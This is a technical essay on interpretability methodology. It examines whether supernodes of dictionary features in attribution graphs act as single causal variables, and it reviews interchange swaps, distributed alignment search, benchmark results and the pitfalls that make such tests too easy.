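Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that perfect agreement is rare in practice. Researchers therefore report the share of cases that agree instead of a pass or fail.

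The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which pairs to use. Success with the Dallas–Oakland pair doesn't show whether the group holds the state or the answer, because swapping the "say Austin" features for "say Sacramento" features would also produce Sacramento. A better source uses a different question, such as "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is". If the group holds the state, the altered model should still output a capital, Sacramento. If the group holds the answer, the output should be Los Angeles, and if it holds neither, Austin.

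*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to addition. The base input is 17 + 25, which requires carrying a one, and the source input is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's should make the model answer 32, rather than 42 (the base's answer) or 77 (the source's).

If the source has the same group value, as Houston does, the answer should stay Austin, even though the "Texas" features will probably have slightly different activations for Houston than for Dallas. This is close to the definition of one variable, but a group of comma features would also pass this test, since swapping it changes nothing. If the answer should stay the same for 40% of the pairs, a useless group can score 40%. Taking the state from several Californian cities in turn is more informative. Oakland, Fresno and San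 Diego should give the group different activations for "California", and each should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

The main advantage of a strict swap over zeroing or steering is that each activation is one the model produces on some input. The combination of activations may still be new to the model, since ordinary text rarely puts Dallas in California.

### Swapping Texas for California

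Lindsey and colleagues ran a version of this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the California features in the graph for the Oakland prompt. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features for Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, and got Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople. The swaps needed a stronger injection when the new features did not represent a US state. They suggest that such features may "fit" less naturally into the circuit for the original prompt.

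These results are strong evidence that the model goes through something like a "which state" step. Otherwise, it is hard to see why features for California would produce "Sacramento" when the prompt doesn't mention California.

Swapping in a labelled group of features at a chosen strength is a looser test than a strict interchange. In a strict interchange, the Texas and California features would both take the values they have on the Oakland prompt, which for the Texas features are presumably at or near zero. Lindsey and colleagues instead set the Texas features to a negative multiple of their normal activation and chose how strongly to inject the California features. In this looser test, a researcher can increase the strength until the answer changes, whereas a strict interchange leaves her nothing to adjust once she has chosen the group and the inputs.

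The extra strength can hide a missing path in the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. After a strict swap, the "Dallas" features would still promote Austin through the shortcut, and the model might still answer Austin. A strong enough California signal would overcome the shortcut, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the two-step diagram was complete.

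A strict swap can also fail because the group is missing some of the features that represent the state. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could use a small Texan town as the base, since the model is less likely to have memorised a shortcut for it. If the strict swap works for the town but fails for Dallas, the shortcut is the more likely cause.

Lindsey and colleagues' swaps also do little to test which features belong in the group, because features taken from a single Oakland prompt give only one example of how the model represents "California".

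### Groups built from probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, an updated version of the 2025 probe-prompting study, ran 44,596 swaps of the looser kind on Gemma-2-2B. Their groups came from a program. For each attribution graph, a language model wrote a handful of short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program recorded where each feature was most active in every probe, then used fixed thresholds to give the feature one of four roles:

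- dictionary features respond to the same word each time;
- concept features respond to several related words;
- relationship features are active diffusely across the text;
- "say X" features, in later layers, respond to small words such as "is" just before the word they seem to promote.

The program grouped features with the same role and name into supernodes. One feature looked like a detector for "is" on the Dallas prompt, but on the probes it was active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital". The program therefore named it "say capital". In the Dallas graph, the program sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

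Birardi and Paulo tested the groups in four domains, using prompts that need two steps. The prompts asked for the capital of the US state a city is in, the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of a painting's painter. Every domain has three fields: the input (Dallas), the intermediate step (Texas) and the answer (Austin). To swap one entity for another, they suppressed the old entity's features and amplified the new one's, with default factors of −2 and 20. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, which is more lenient than requiring it as the next token.

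If a swap failed, a program searched for a better amplification factor. It tried seven values from 0.1 to 20 and stopped at the first success. If none worked, it tried six more in the range where the model's output changed fastest. For the labelled groups, Birardi and Paulo also tried all seven combinations of the three fields and kept the best result for each pair.

As in the 2025 version, the controls were random features, matched in number and layer, and the graph's most influential features, matched in total influence. For the random control, the researchers kept the best of three sets per pair. Both controls had the search over strengths, but neither had the search over fields. The fairest comparison is therefore with labelled groups that had only the strength search:

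| Domain | Labelled, both searches | Labelled, strength search only | Random | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 43.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups do better than the controls in every row, but by much less without the search over fields. For paintings, the control with influential features covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and the gap between it and the labelled groups could be due to chance. Paintings may be difficult partly because the answers are first names, and names like "Claude" and "Pablo" have many associations besides a painter.

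The 0.7% success rate for random features in US states may be too low. Birardi and Paulo's detailed results list a 4.6% success rate for the same kind of random sets before any search, and keeping the best result for each pair can't have lowered it. But even if 4.6% is correct and the three random sets always succeeded on different pairs, their combined success rate would be only about 14%.

The search over fields also affects how to interpret a success. If "state" is a complete intermediate variable, swapping the state features alone should be enough to change the capital. At the default strength, this worked for 24.1% of pairs. Swapping only the answer features worked for 19.8%, and swapping both worked for 43.6%. Successes that involve the answer features are weaker evidence for an intermediate step, because those features may promote the new answer directly. The 72.8% therefore measures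 how often swapping some combination of labelled groups can redirect the model, while the 24.1% is closer to a test of the "state" box. For books, swapping the book's features alone worked more often, in 63.3% of pairs.

Adding the input features to the swap usually lowered the success rate. In the books domain, swapping the book and the author worked for 66.7% of pairs, but also swapping the character reduced this to 5.6%. Under the simple causal model, also changing the character shouldn't matter once the book is fixed.

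At the default strength, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did for books (88% of runs against 64%), products (87% against 64%) and paintings (74% against 38%). The labelled groups suppressed it more often only for US states (93% against 83%). Many large edits will stop a model from saying "Austin", so the loss of an answer is poor evidence for a group's label. An edit is much less likely to produce a particular new answer by accident.

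Birardi and Paulo also compared their program's groups with a person's, taken from a published hand-labelled graph for the Dallas prompt that had about 20 features in five supernodes. They used Dallas as the new entity and each of the other 49 states as the old one. The program's groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 states, the human's for 38, and a control for none. Birardi and Paulo call this the random control in their summary, but in their detailed results they describe it as the human's features with the labels shuffled. The control also included the search over fields, which makes it a better check on the labels than random features would be.

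The human's groups needed only about four amplified features per run to redirect an answer to Austin, while the program's used 97, so most of the program's features may be unnecessary for this. They may still belong to the same variable as the few that change the answer, or they may only share a name with them. But in the products domain, when Facebook was the new entity, amplifying all 67 of its features sometimes produced "Mark Zuckerberg", while amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential never did.

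Another result from the Dallas experiment suggests how much the search over fields contributes. Swapping the 21, 100 and 200 most influential features succeeded for 6%, 12% and 2% of the states. In an earlier run, the program used its labels to pick fields from these same sets, and swapping succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82%. The researchers reasonably discarded that run as an unfair comparison, because the control was meant to work without the labels. But the run suggests that the labels were useful largely for identifying which features to leave out.

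Birardi and Paulo adopt a scheme with three levels of interpretive claim and say their method can't support the highest, "full mechanistic identification of latent variables". This caution is warranted because they chose the strength and the fields by whether the swap worked, and always multiplied every member of a field by the same factor. A group can pass such a test if it contains a few features that promote the right answer, whatever the others do.

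### Learning the direction instead of choosing a group

A swap can fail because the researcher picked the wrong units, even if the variable is there. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that answers "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and it answers "yes" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1.88, and in every other case it is too small, so the network is always right. The natural guess is that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second.

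We can test the guess by swapping h1 from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). If h1 held the first input, both inputs would now be 1 and the answer should be "yes". But h1 becomes 0.60, h2 stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 gives "no". The mixture 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, however, equals x1 exactly. If we swap that mixture and leave the perpendicular direction unchanged, the network answers "yes".

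Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such mixtures automatically. The researcher specifies a simple causal model and a place in the network to look for one of its variables. DAS starts with random perpendicular directions in the activations at that place. It runs the network on one input, but replaces the values along those directions with the values from another input. It then adjusts the directions, leaving the network itself unchanged, so that the output after the swap more often matches the causal model's prediction.

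This reverses the usual order of work on supernodes. An analyst who makes a supernode starts with features, gives them a label and then tests their effect. DAS starts with the effect that the variable should have and looks for whatever produces it. The result comes with no list of member features, but it can serve as a yardstick. If the learned directions score 90% and a hand-made group in the same place scores 50%, the group is probably missing part of the variable or includes something else. (The comparison isn't quite fair to the group, because a flexible enough search can fit variables that the network doesn't use.)

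Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and answers whether either both pairs match or neither does. They found directions for the two intermediate comparisons with 100% accuracy. They also got 100% on a language task where the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

These two perfect scores meant different things. In the language task, Geiger and colleagues could split the "entailment" variable into separate representations of the two words. The model had brought the words together in one place but hadn't yet computed how they were related. In the matching task, no such split was possible, and the network had replaced its representations of the objects with a representation of whether they matched. So even a perfect swap score for a supernode doesn't rule out separate parts inside the group, which the model could use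 differently.

### How dictionary features compare

MIB uses the same swaps to score different methods of locating a variable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with sets of sparse autoencoder features and with sets of "neurons", meaning single coordinates of the model's internal state. For both kinds of set, they trained a program to choose the units that maximised the swap score on training examples. This helped the autoencoder features more than choosing them by human-written labels would have.

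DAS did best overall, and the dictionary features did no better than the neurons. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a follow-up competition, list scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The first number is the average over layers, in per cent, and the number in brackets is for the best layer:

| What the program swapped | Carry in addition | Position of the right option | Letter of the right option |
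|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Selected neurons | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Selected dictionary features | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Whole state | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

The last two columns come from multiple-choice questions. The hypothesis is that the model first computes the right option's position in the list and then looks up its letter. To distinguish position from letter, some source prompts differ from the base prompt in both the right option's position and the letters used. Swapping in the source's position should make the model output the letter at that position in the base prompt, while swapping in the source's letter should make it output the source's letter.

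In the best layer, swapping the whole state at one token scores 100% for the letter, which is unsurprising because the state near the end of the computation is largely the answer. Position is a harder test because a swap that also carries over the letter gives the wrong result. On position, the best dictionary features score slightly below the whole state and far below DAS.

The carry scores are low for every method. The methods may all have failed to find the right directions, or Llama may not add by carrying a one the way people learn to at school. An interchange score tests the group and the simple causal model together, so when it is low, either may be wrong.

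These results weaken the assumption that dictionary features are naturally the right pieces to build variables from, but they don't settle whether supernodes act as causal variables. MIB swaps units in one layer at a time, while a supernode can span many layers, and the features in attribution graphs usually come from transcoders, not sparse autoencoders.

### Do the other variables stay the same?

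The swap should change Austin to Sacramento and leave everything that doesn't depend on the state unchanged. If a researcher replaces the group's Texas value with its California value on the Dallas prompt and then asks which football team plays in the city, the answer should still be the Cowboys. If the answer becomes a Californian team, the group contains information about the city as well as the state.

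Lindsey and colleagues tested part of this by inhibiting their groups. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and inhibiting "capital" did the reverse. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups were at least distinct enough that one could be reduced without much change in the other, although the researchers measured only the groups in their diagram.

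A more demanding check uses two sources at once. Suppose the base prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researcher takes the "state" group from a prompt about Oakland, and the group that represents what is being asked for from "the largest city in the state containing Savannah". If the two groups are separate variables, the model should answer Los Angeles, which is not the right answer to any of the three prompts.

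Huang and colleagues built a dataset called RAVEL in 2024 to test this kind of separation with facts about cities. A model that knows about Paris knows its country, continent and language. If a researcher swaps in only the country from Tokyo, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Arad and colleagues report these scores for Llama 3.1 8B, in the same format as before:

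| What the program swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Selected dictionary features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Non-linear version of DAS | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

Swapping the whole state is a useful baseline because it should change all three facts about the city at once, so it can do well on questions about the fact that should change but not on questions about the facts that should stay the same. Swapping just the selected dictionary features works only slightly better for country (57% against 53% in the best layer) and no better for language. So even a set of features a program picked to represent "country" may do little to separate the country from other facts about the city.

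The last row of the table comes from a competition team that added a simple non-linear step to DAS. A more complex version scored about the same. Arad and colleagues call the gains significant but want more controls, because very flexible methods can find variables that aren't in the model.

Researchers can also look for side effects by measuring how much of the model's state a swap replaces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They treated each prompt as having three attributes: the name the model should give, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. To change one attribute, they removed one dictionary feature from the model's state and added one from a prompt that differed only in that attribute. They checked whether the model predicted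 the same next token as it did with the whole state from the other prompt.

They also recorded what share of the original state the removed feature had accounted for, to detect swaps that replace more than the intended attribute. A large enough dictionary could have a separate feature for each of the roughly 100,000 combinations of the three attributes. Swapping one such feature would always give the right answer, but it would replace all three attributes to change one.

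Standard sparse autoencoders did much worse than a reference dictionary that the researchers had built from the known attributes. A newer type of dictionary, which allowed only three active features at a time, was competitive with the reference. This was clearest when a program chose the features that brought the state closest to the correct one, and less clear when it chose the features that best matched the attribute's label. All of these dictionaries had been trained on examples of the task, and standard ones trained on general text did even worse. An analyst who groups general-purpose features by label therefore faces both disadvantages.

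Features can also look separate and still affect one another's concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that varied in four known ways: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most dictionary features responded to only one of these concepts. Each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier kept improving noticeably until it used at least ten of them. By the usual standards, an analyst could have sorted these features into four groups, one for each concept.

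When Mueller and colleagues steered individual features, though, each one generally affected several concepts, even when the concepts were uncorrelated in the dictionary's training data, and even though the features acted on separate parts of the model's internal state. They conclude that separate representations don't guarantee separate control. Steering a whole group might have a more specific effect if its members' side effects cancelled out. But if the side effects point the same way, they will add up, and a researcher who looks only at the intended answer won't notice.

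## How can a group pass these tests without being one variable?

Passing a test is good evidence that a group is one variable only if a group that isn't one would probably fail. Many common experiments on supernodes don't meet this standard.

### Effects guaranteed in advance

Researchers compute the edges of an attribution graph with the model's attention patterns frozen, and they usually freeze the same patterns when they check those edges. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to feature B, so the edge between them is 2. If a researcher ablates A, the input to B falls by 2. This result is almost guaranteed, because the experiment multiplies the same activation by the same fixed weight as the graph did.

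Ameisen and colleagues write that, in their own experiments, direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is certain when the edited range ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input. Indirect effects are more informative. If A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a token more likely, then inhibiting A will reduce B almost automatically, but C and the token may not respond as the graph predicts. Constrained patching can hide these indirect effects because it holds the MLP outputs in the edited range fixed.

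Forced effects are a particular problem when comparing the members of a group. If two "Texas" features have parallel edges in the graph, ablating each one with attention frozen will show parallel effects on their direct targets. These ablations measure the same thing as the edges, so they add no independent evidence. Forced effects probably also explain part of the 0.72 rank correlation between the graph's estimates and real ablations. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so some of the effects it counted must have been nearly forced.

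In a harder check, Ameisen and colleagues also compared how an edit spreads through the graph's simplified model and through the real model. One layer after the edit, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects could diverge much more than their directions. So a graph is least reliable for distant effects, which would test a group best. If a distant effect that the graph predicts fails to appear, the graph may be wrong even though the group does act as one variable.

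### The best of many tries

Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try an edit at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. Suppose a useless group has a 5% chance of an impressive result at any one layer. If 17 layers were tried and their results were independent, at least one would look impressive 58% of the time. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

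Neuroscientists know this problem from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested a great many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT. It records the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and tests for correlations between each sentence's sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Some correlations pass the usual significance threshold, although the model had learned nothing. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

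Searching over strengths, or over which labelled features to include, raises the success rate in the same way, as the probe-prompting swaps showed. A search over the group's members is easier to overlook. An analyst who keeps the five of 100 candidate features with the most similar effects will naturally report that the five have similar effects. Part of that similarity will be luck, so the effects will be less similar on new prompts.

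Researchers can also search over examples. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs automatically, used a language model's ratings to narrow them down to ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active when the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River", so the model may have been planning to name a river. They present the search as a way to find hypotheses, and it is a good one. But if you pick an example out of 1,000 because it is striking, you need other examples to test the hypothesis.

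In a fair comparison, random groups get the same search as the tested group. Twenty random groups can be enough, because the tested group would beat all of them by luck only 1 time in 21, or just under 5% of the time.

### States the model never reaches

When Ameisen and colleagues add a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set its activation much higher than normal. Activations this high can make unequal features look the same.

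Suppose the model is evenly split between "Austin" and another answer. One feature contributes 2 to the log-odds of "Austin" and another contributes 0.2. Doubling the first feature raises the probability of "Austin" from 50% to 88%, while doubling the second raises it to only 55%. Multiplying the first feature by 20 raises the probability to nearly 100%, and multiplying the second by 20 raises it to 98%. A researcher who tried only the factor of 20 might conclude that the features are interchangeable, even though the first contributes ten times as much as the second.

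An inserted feature may also act through connections that the model doesn't normally use. Millions of features share one residual stream, so most pairs have some connection, even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections interference. They checked a sample of features on about 150 million tokens, and even among the largest positive connections, a sizeable share linked features that were never active together in that sample, though a larger one might have found some of them active together. Such a connection normally has no effect, but if a researcher forces one of the two features on in an unusual context, the other may respond, and the response will look like part of the model's mechanism.

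The results of unusual edits are also easy to over-interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally outputs 95 for 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues set its features for the final 6 to the negative of their usual values, it output 98 with high confidence. The same edit to the features for the final 9 produced 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first result, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would have made the second result 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues advise being skeptical of such numerology.

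### Waking a dormant pathway

A swap can even change the answer through a direction that normally plays no part in the computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a two-dimensional picture to explain how.

Suppose a model's activations at one location are points on a plane, with the base prompt at (1, 0) and the source prompt at (−1, 0). Nothing later in the model depends on the horizontal position, so the horizontal direction is causally disconnected. The vertical position does affect later layers, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt, so the vertical direction is dormant. Swapping either coordinate alone between the two prompts therefore has no effect on later layers.

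We can also swap along the diagonal halfway between the horizontal and vertical directions, where the base prompt's position is 0.71 and the source prompt's is −0.71. Replacing the first value with the second, while keeping the position at right angles to the diagonal fixed, moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The vertical value is now −1, and later layers respond to it, so a difference that the model wasn't using can now affect the output.

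The same thing happens in a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h2 + h3, so the signal travels through h3. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping along the diagonal of h1 and h2 instead changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), which also gives an output of 5, so the two swaps are equally successful if judged by the output alone.

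Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names, first in the MLP of one layer and then in the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. They measured how far each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the other name, where more than 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average:

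| Swapped part | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

Swapping one direction inside the MLP cut the lead by nearly half, even though swapping the whole MLP slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights can't pass on eliminated most of that effect. At least three-quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP are disconnected in this way, so a search has plenty of room to find a direction like this one. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and the researchers regard it as a real variable.

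Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that the check would also reject directions that everyone accepts. In the tiny network, even h3 has a disconnected part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

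This calculation leaves the remaining direction at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1 to increase the loss, but here it reduces the loss, giving hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The "illusory" diagonal also passes the rescaled check, because the network has a single output and its weights respond to only one direction. So this example is too small to show whether the check works.

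Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. One swap changes 4% of answers in a model that gets about 92% right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They also note that the right name's lead can halve without any change in behaviour, as when its probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. This is true, but GPT-2 small usually favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on these prompts. Halving its lead in logits would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one layer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may just carry the answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

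The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Makelov and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which a component contains two directions that both carry the variable but whose effects normally cancel. The swap changes one direction but not the other. Wu and colleagues would count this as a discovery about the model's causal structure. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still lists subspace swaps among the methods that can create illusions.

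A supernode can appear to cause an answer even when a feature outside it cancels its effect. Suppose a feature in the "Texas" supernode adds 3 to the score for "Austin", and a feature outside the supernode always subtracts 3 when this happens. Together they contribute nothing, but if a researcher swaps only the feature in the supernode, the score changes by 3.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

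DAS looks for straight directions in a model's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A researcher could use a more flexible map, itself a neural network, to translate between the model's internal state and the variables of a simple causal model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task. Their proof has five assumptions:

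- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can;
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states;
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

A flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a distinct internal state, the map can assign each state the value the algorithm should have at that step for that input. After a swap, it can return an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

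Experiments show that such maps can be learned. In the task where a network decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't, linear maps scored noticeably worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. This drop seemed to show where the network stopped representing the two comparisons in an accessible form, but it didn't appear with non-linear maps, which scored nearly perfectly at every layer. A non-linear map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for it.

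The same happened with Pythia, a family of small language models, on the task with two names. Flexible maps scored 100% on models with random weights. They could also fit the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. A linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

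The flexible maps did have low accuracy when the test prompts used names that hadn't appeared in training. They handled new prompts with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out set would not have exposed the problem. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

They advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the model represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that belief, reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers have, however, found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, and Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some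 concepts non-linearly. Linear maps are a sensible default for language models but not a complete safeguard, because they too sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a supernode whose group value is the sum of its members' activations, because a sum is a very rigid map. But choosing the members adds a lot of flexibility. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five features from 1,000, and a program searching them may find a group that fits a few dozen prompts by chance. The risk is greater if the program can also choose any function of the members' activations as the group value, since a handful of exact activations may be enough to identify the prompt.

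### Readable labels

A convincing label can make people trust a group before anyone has tested it. Patel and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 mini a short description of every feature in a graph and asked it to sort the features into named supernodes. The model started with the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and cleaned up the result. It received no information about the features' layers, their positions in the prompt, or the edges between them.

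Two tests compared its groups with human ones. In the first, a language model reads a description of the group and picks the one real member from ten feature descriptions. In the second, the model picks which five of ten texts activate a member.

| Grouping | Finds the member | Finds the texts | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Program, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
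| Program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 50% | – |

By these measures, the program's groups were at least about as easy to interpret as the human ones. However, the first test favours the program, which built its groups by reading the same kind of description that the test uses. The highest score, for groups averaging 26 features, may also be misleading, because the wrong options come from features left out of every group. Once the program has considered the whole graph, these are mostly features it judged irrelevant. Neither test changes anything in the model, so a group could score 100% on both even if half of its members had no effect.

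Patel and colleagues also tried 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The program produced a group for the middle step in 97 cases. Of the other three graphs, two contained suitable features that the program missed, and one contained none. The program had access to the prompt and the model's most likely answers, which suggested what to look for. However, its instructions were to name groups from the feature descriptions, and it didn't invent a group for the graph with no suitable features.

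They checked whether these groups mattered by setting each whole group to zero or doubling it. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling raised it, both on questions the model had got right and on ones it had got wrong. This is good evidence that the groups contain features involved in the middle step. But, as with other whole-group edits, a single member could have produced the entire effect. The 97% measures how often the program found a plausible box, whether or not that box was one variable.

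Other findings also give reason to be wary of labels. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that neurons whose activity closely tracked a concept could have little or no effect on tasks that used the concept. Others have found features that look interpretable in transformers with random weights. On arithmetic questions, the labels from Patel and colleagues' program were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had established. Patel and colleagues rightly treat the groups as hypotheses for further study.

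### Controls for each problem

| Problem | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forced effects | Measure effects at least two steps downstream, and let attention change | Only direct targets respond |
| Searching | Choose layers, strengths and members on some prompts, then test on others | The effect shrinks on the new prompts |
| Unnatural states | Start with small edits and increase them gradually | Members look alike only at large factors |
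| Dormant or cancelling pathways | Swap the whole layer too, and remove disconnected directions | A part has a large effect but the whole has none |
| Flexible maps | Fix the form of the group value, and hold out whole names or places | Accuracy collapses on unseen names |
| Readable labels | Edit members one at a time, and change their mix at a fixed group value | Members share a label but not their effects |

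*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running the same analysis on a control network with the same architecture and random weights. If that network also yields well-labelled groups that pass, the tests are too easy. For supernodes, this could mean training a new transcoder, which takes a lot of compute. Randomising one block of the model, rotating its internal state at one layer, or shuffling the labels takes less. The control is still weak, because a "Texas" box that mixed two quite different variables from a trained model could easily beat a random network.

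## Does a group built on one prompt stay a unit on others?

The three features in the "Digital" box all respond to a word beginning with D, which is the property that matters on the acronym prompt. That prompt gives no information about how they behave when another property matters. On a new prompt, all three may be active but have different effects, or only one may be active, along with features outside the box.

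Partial activity is probably very common. In the "during" check, for example, every feature was active on only some of the twelve prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that each feature may represent a different kind of context in which someone would write "during". They add that this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different features from the same category may be active on different prompts.

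However, a group can still be a unit when different members are active on different prompts. Suppose "during" features A and B have activations 4 and 2 on one prompt, while C alone is active on another, at 6. If the group's value is the sum of its activations, it is 6 on both prompts. A researcher can copy the group's state from the second prompt into the first, changing A, B and C from 4, 2 and 0 to 0, 0 and 6. If the group acts as one variable, nothing downstream should change. This is the fixed-value test with both mixtures taken from the model's own activations. It only works if the group includes C, which an analyst who looked at only the first prompt would have missed.

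### One label, different members

A group can look more stable than it is when a program builds new groups for every graph. Patel and colleagues found a group for the middle step on 97 of 100 questions about capitals, but their program chose the members separately each time, so groups with the same label may have contained different features.

Birardi and Paulo measured how much the features themselves carry over. For each pair of graphs in a domain, they divided the number of features in both graphs by the number in either. They describe this as a comparison between wordings, but the number of pairs (1,225 for the 50 US states) matches the number of pairs of different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland. They also checked how often a feature that appeared in both graphs was in the same supernode in each:

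| Domain | Overlap | Overlap in early layers | Overlap in late layers | Shared features in the same supernode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 47% | 54% | 29% | 77% |
| Books | 31% | 35% | 18% | 48% |
| Products | 36% | 50% | 16% | 65% |
| Paintings | 29% | 30% | 21% | 71% |

The 48% for books is probably too low, because the program did not reliably match literary names. Low overlap in late layers is not a failure either, since a "say Austin" feature should not be active when the answer is Sacramento. Comparing prompts about Dallas and Houston, which are both in Texas, would be a fairer test of the "Texas" group.

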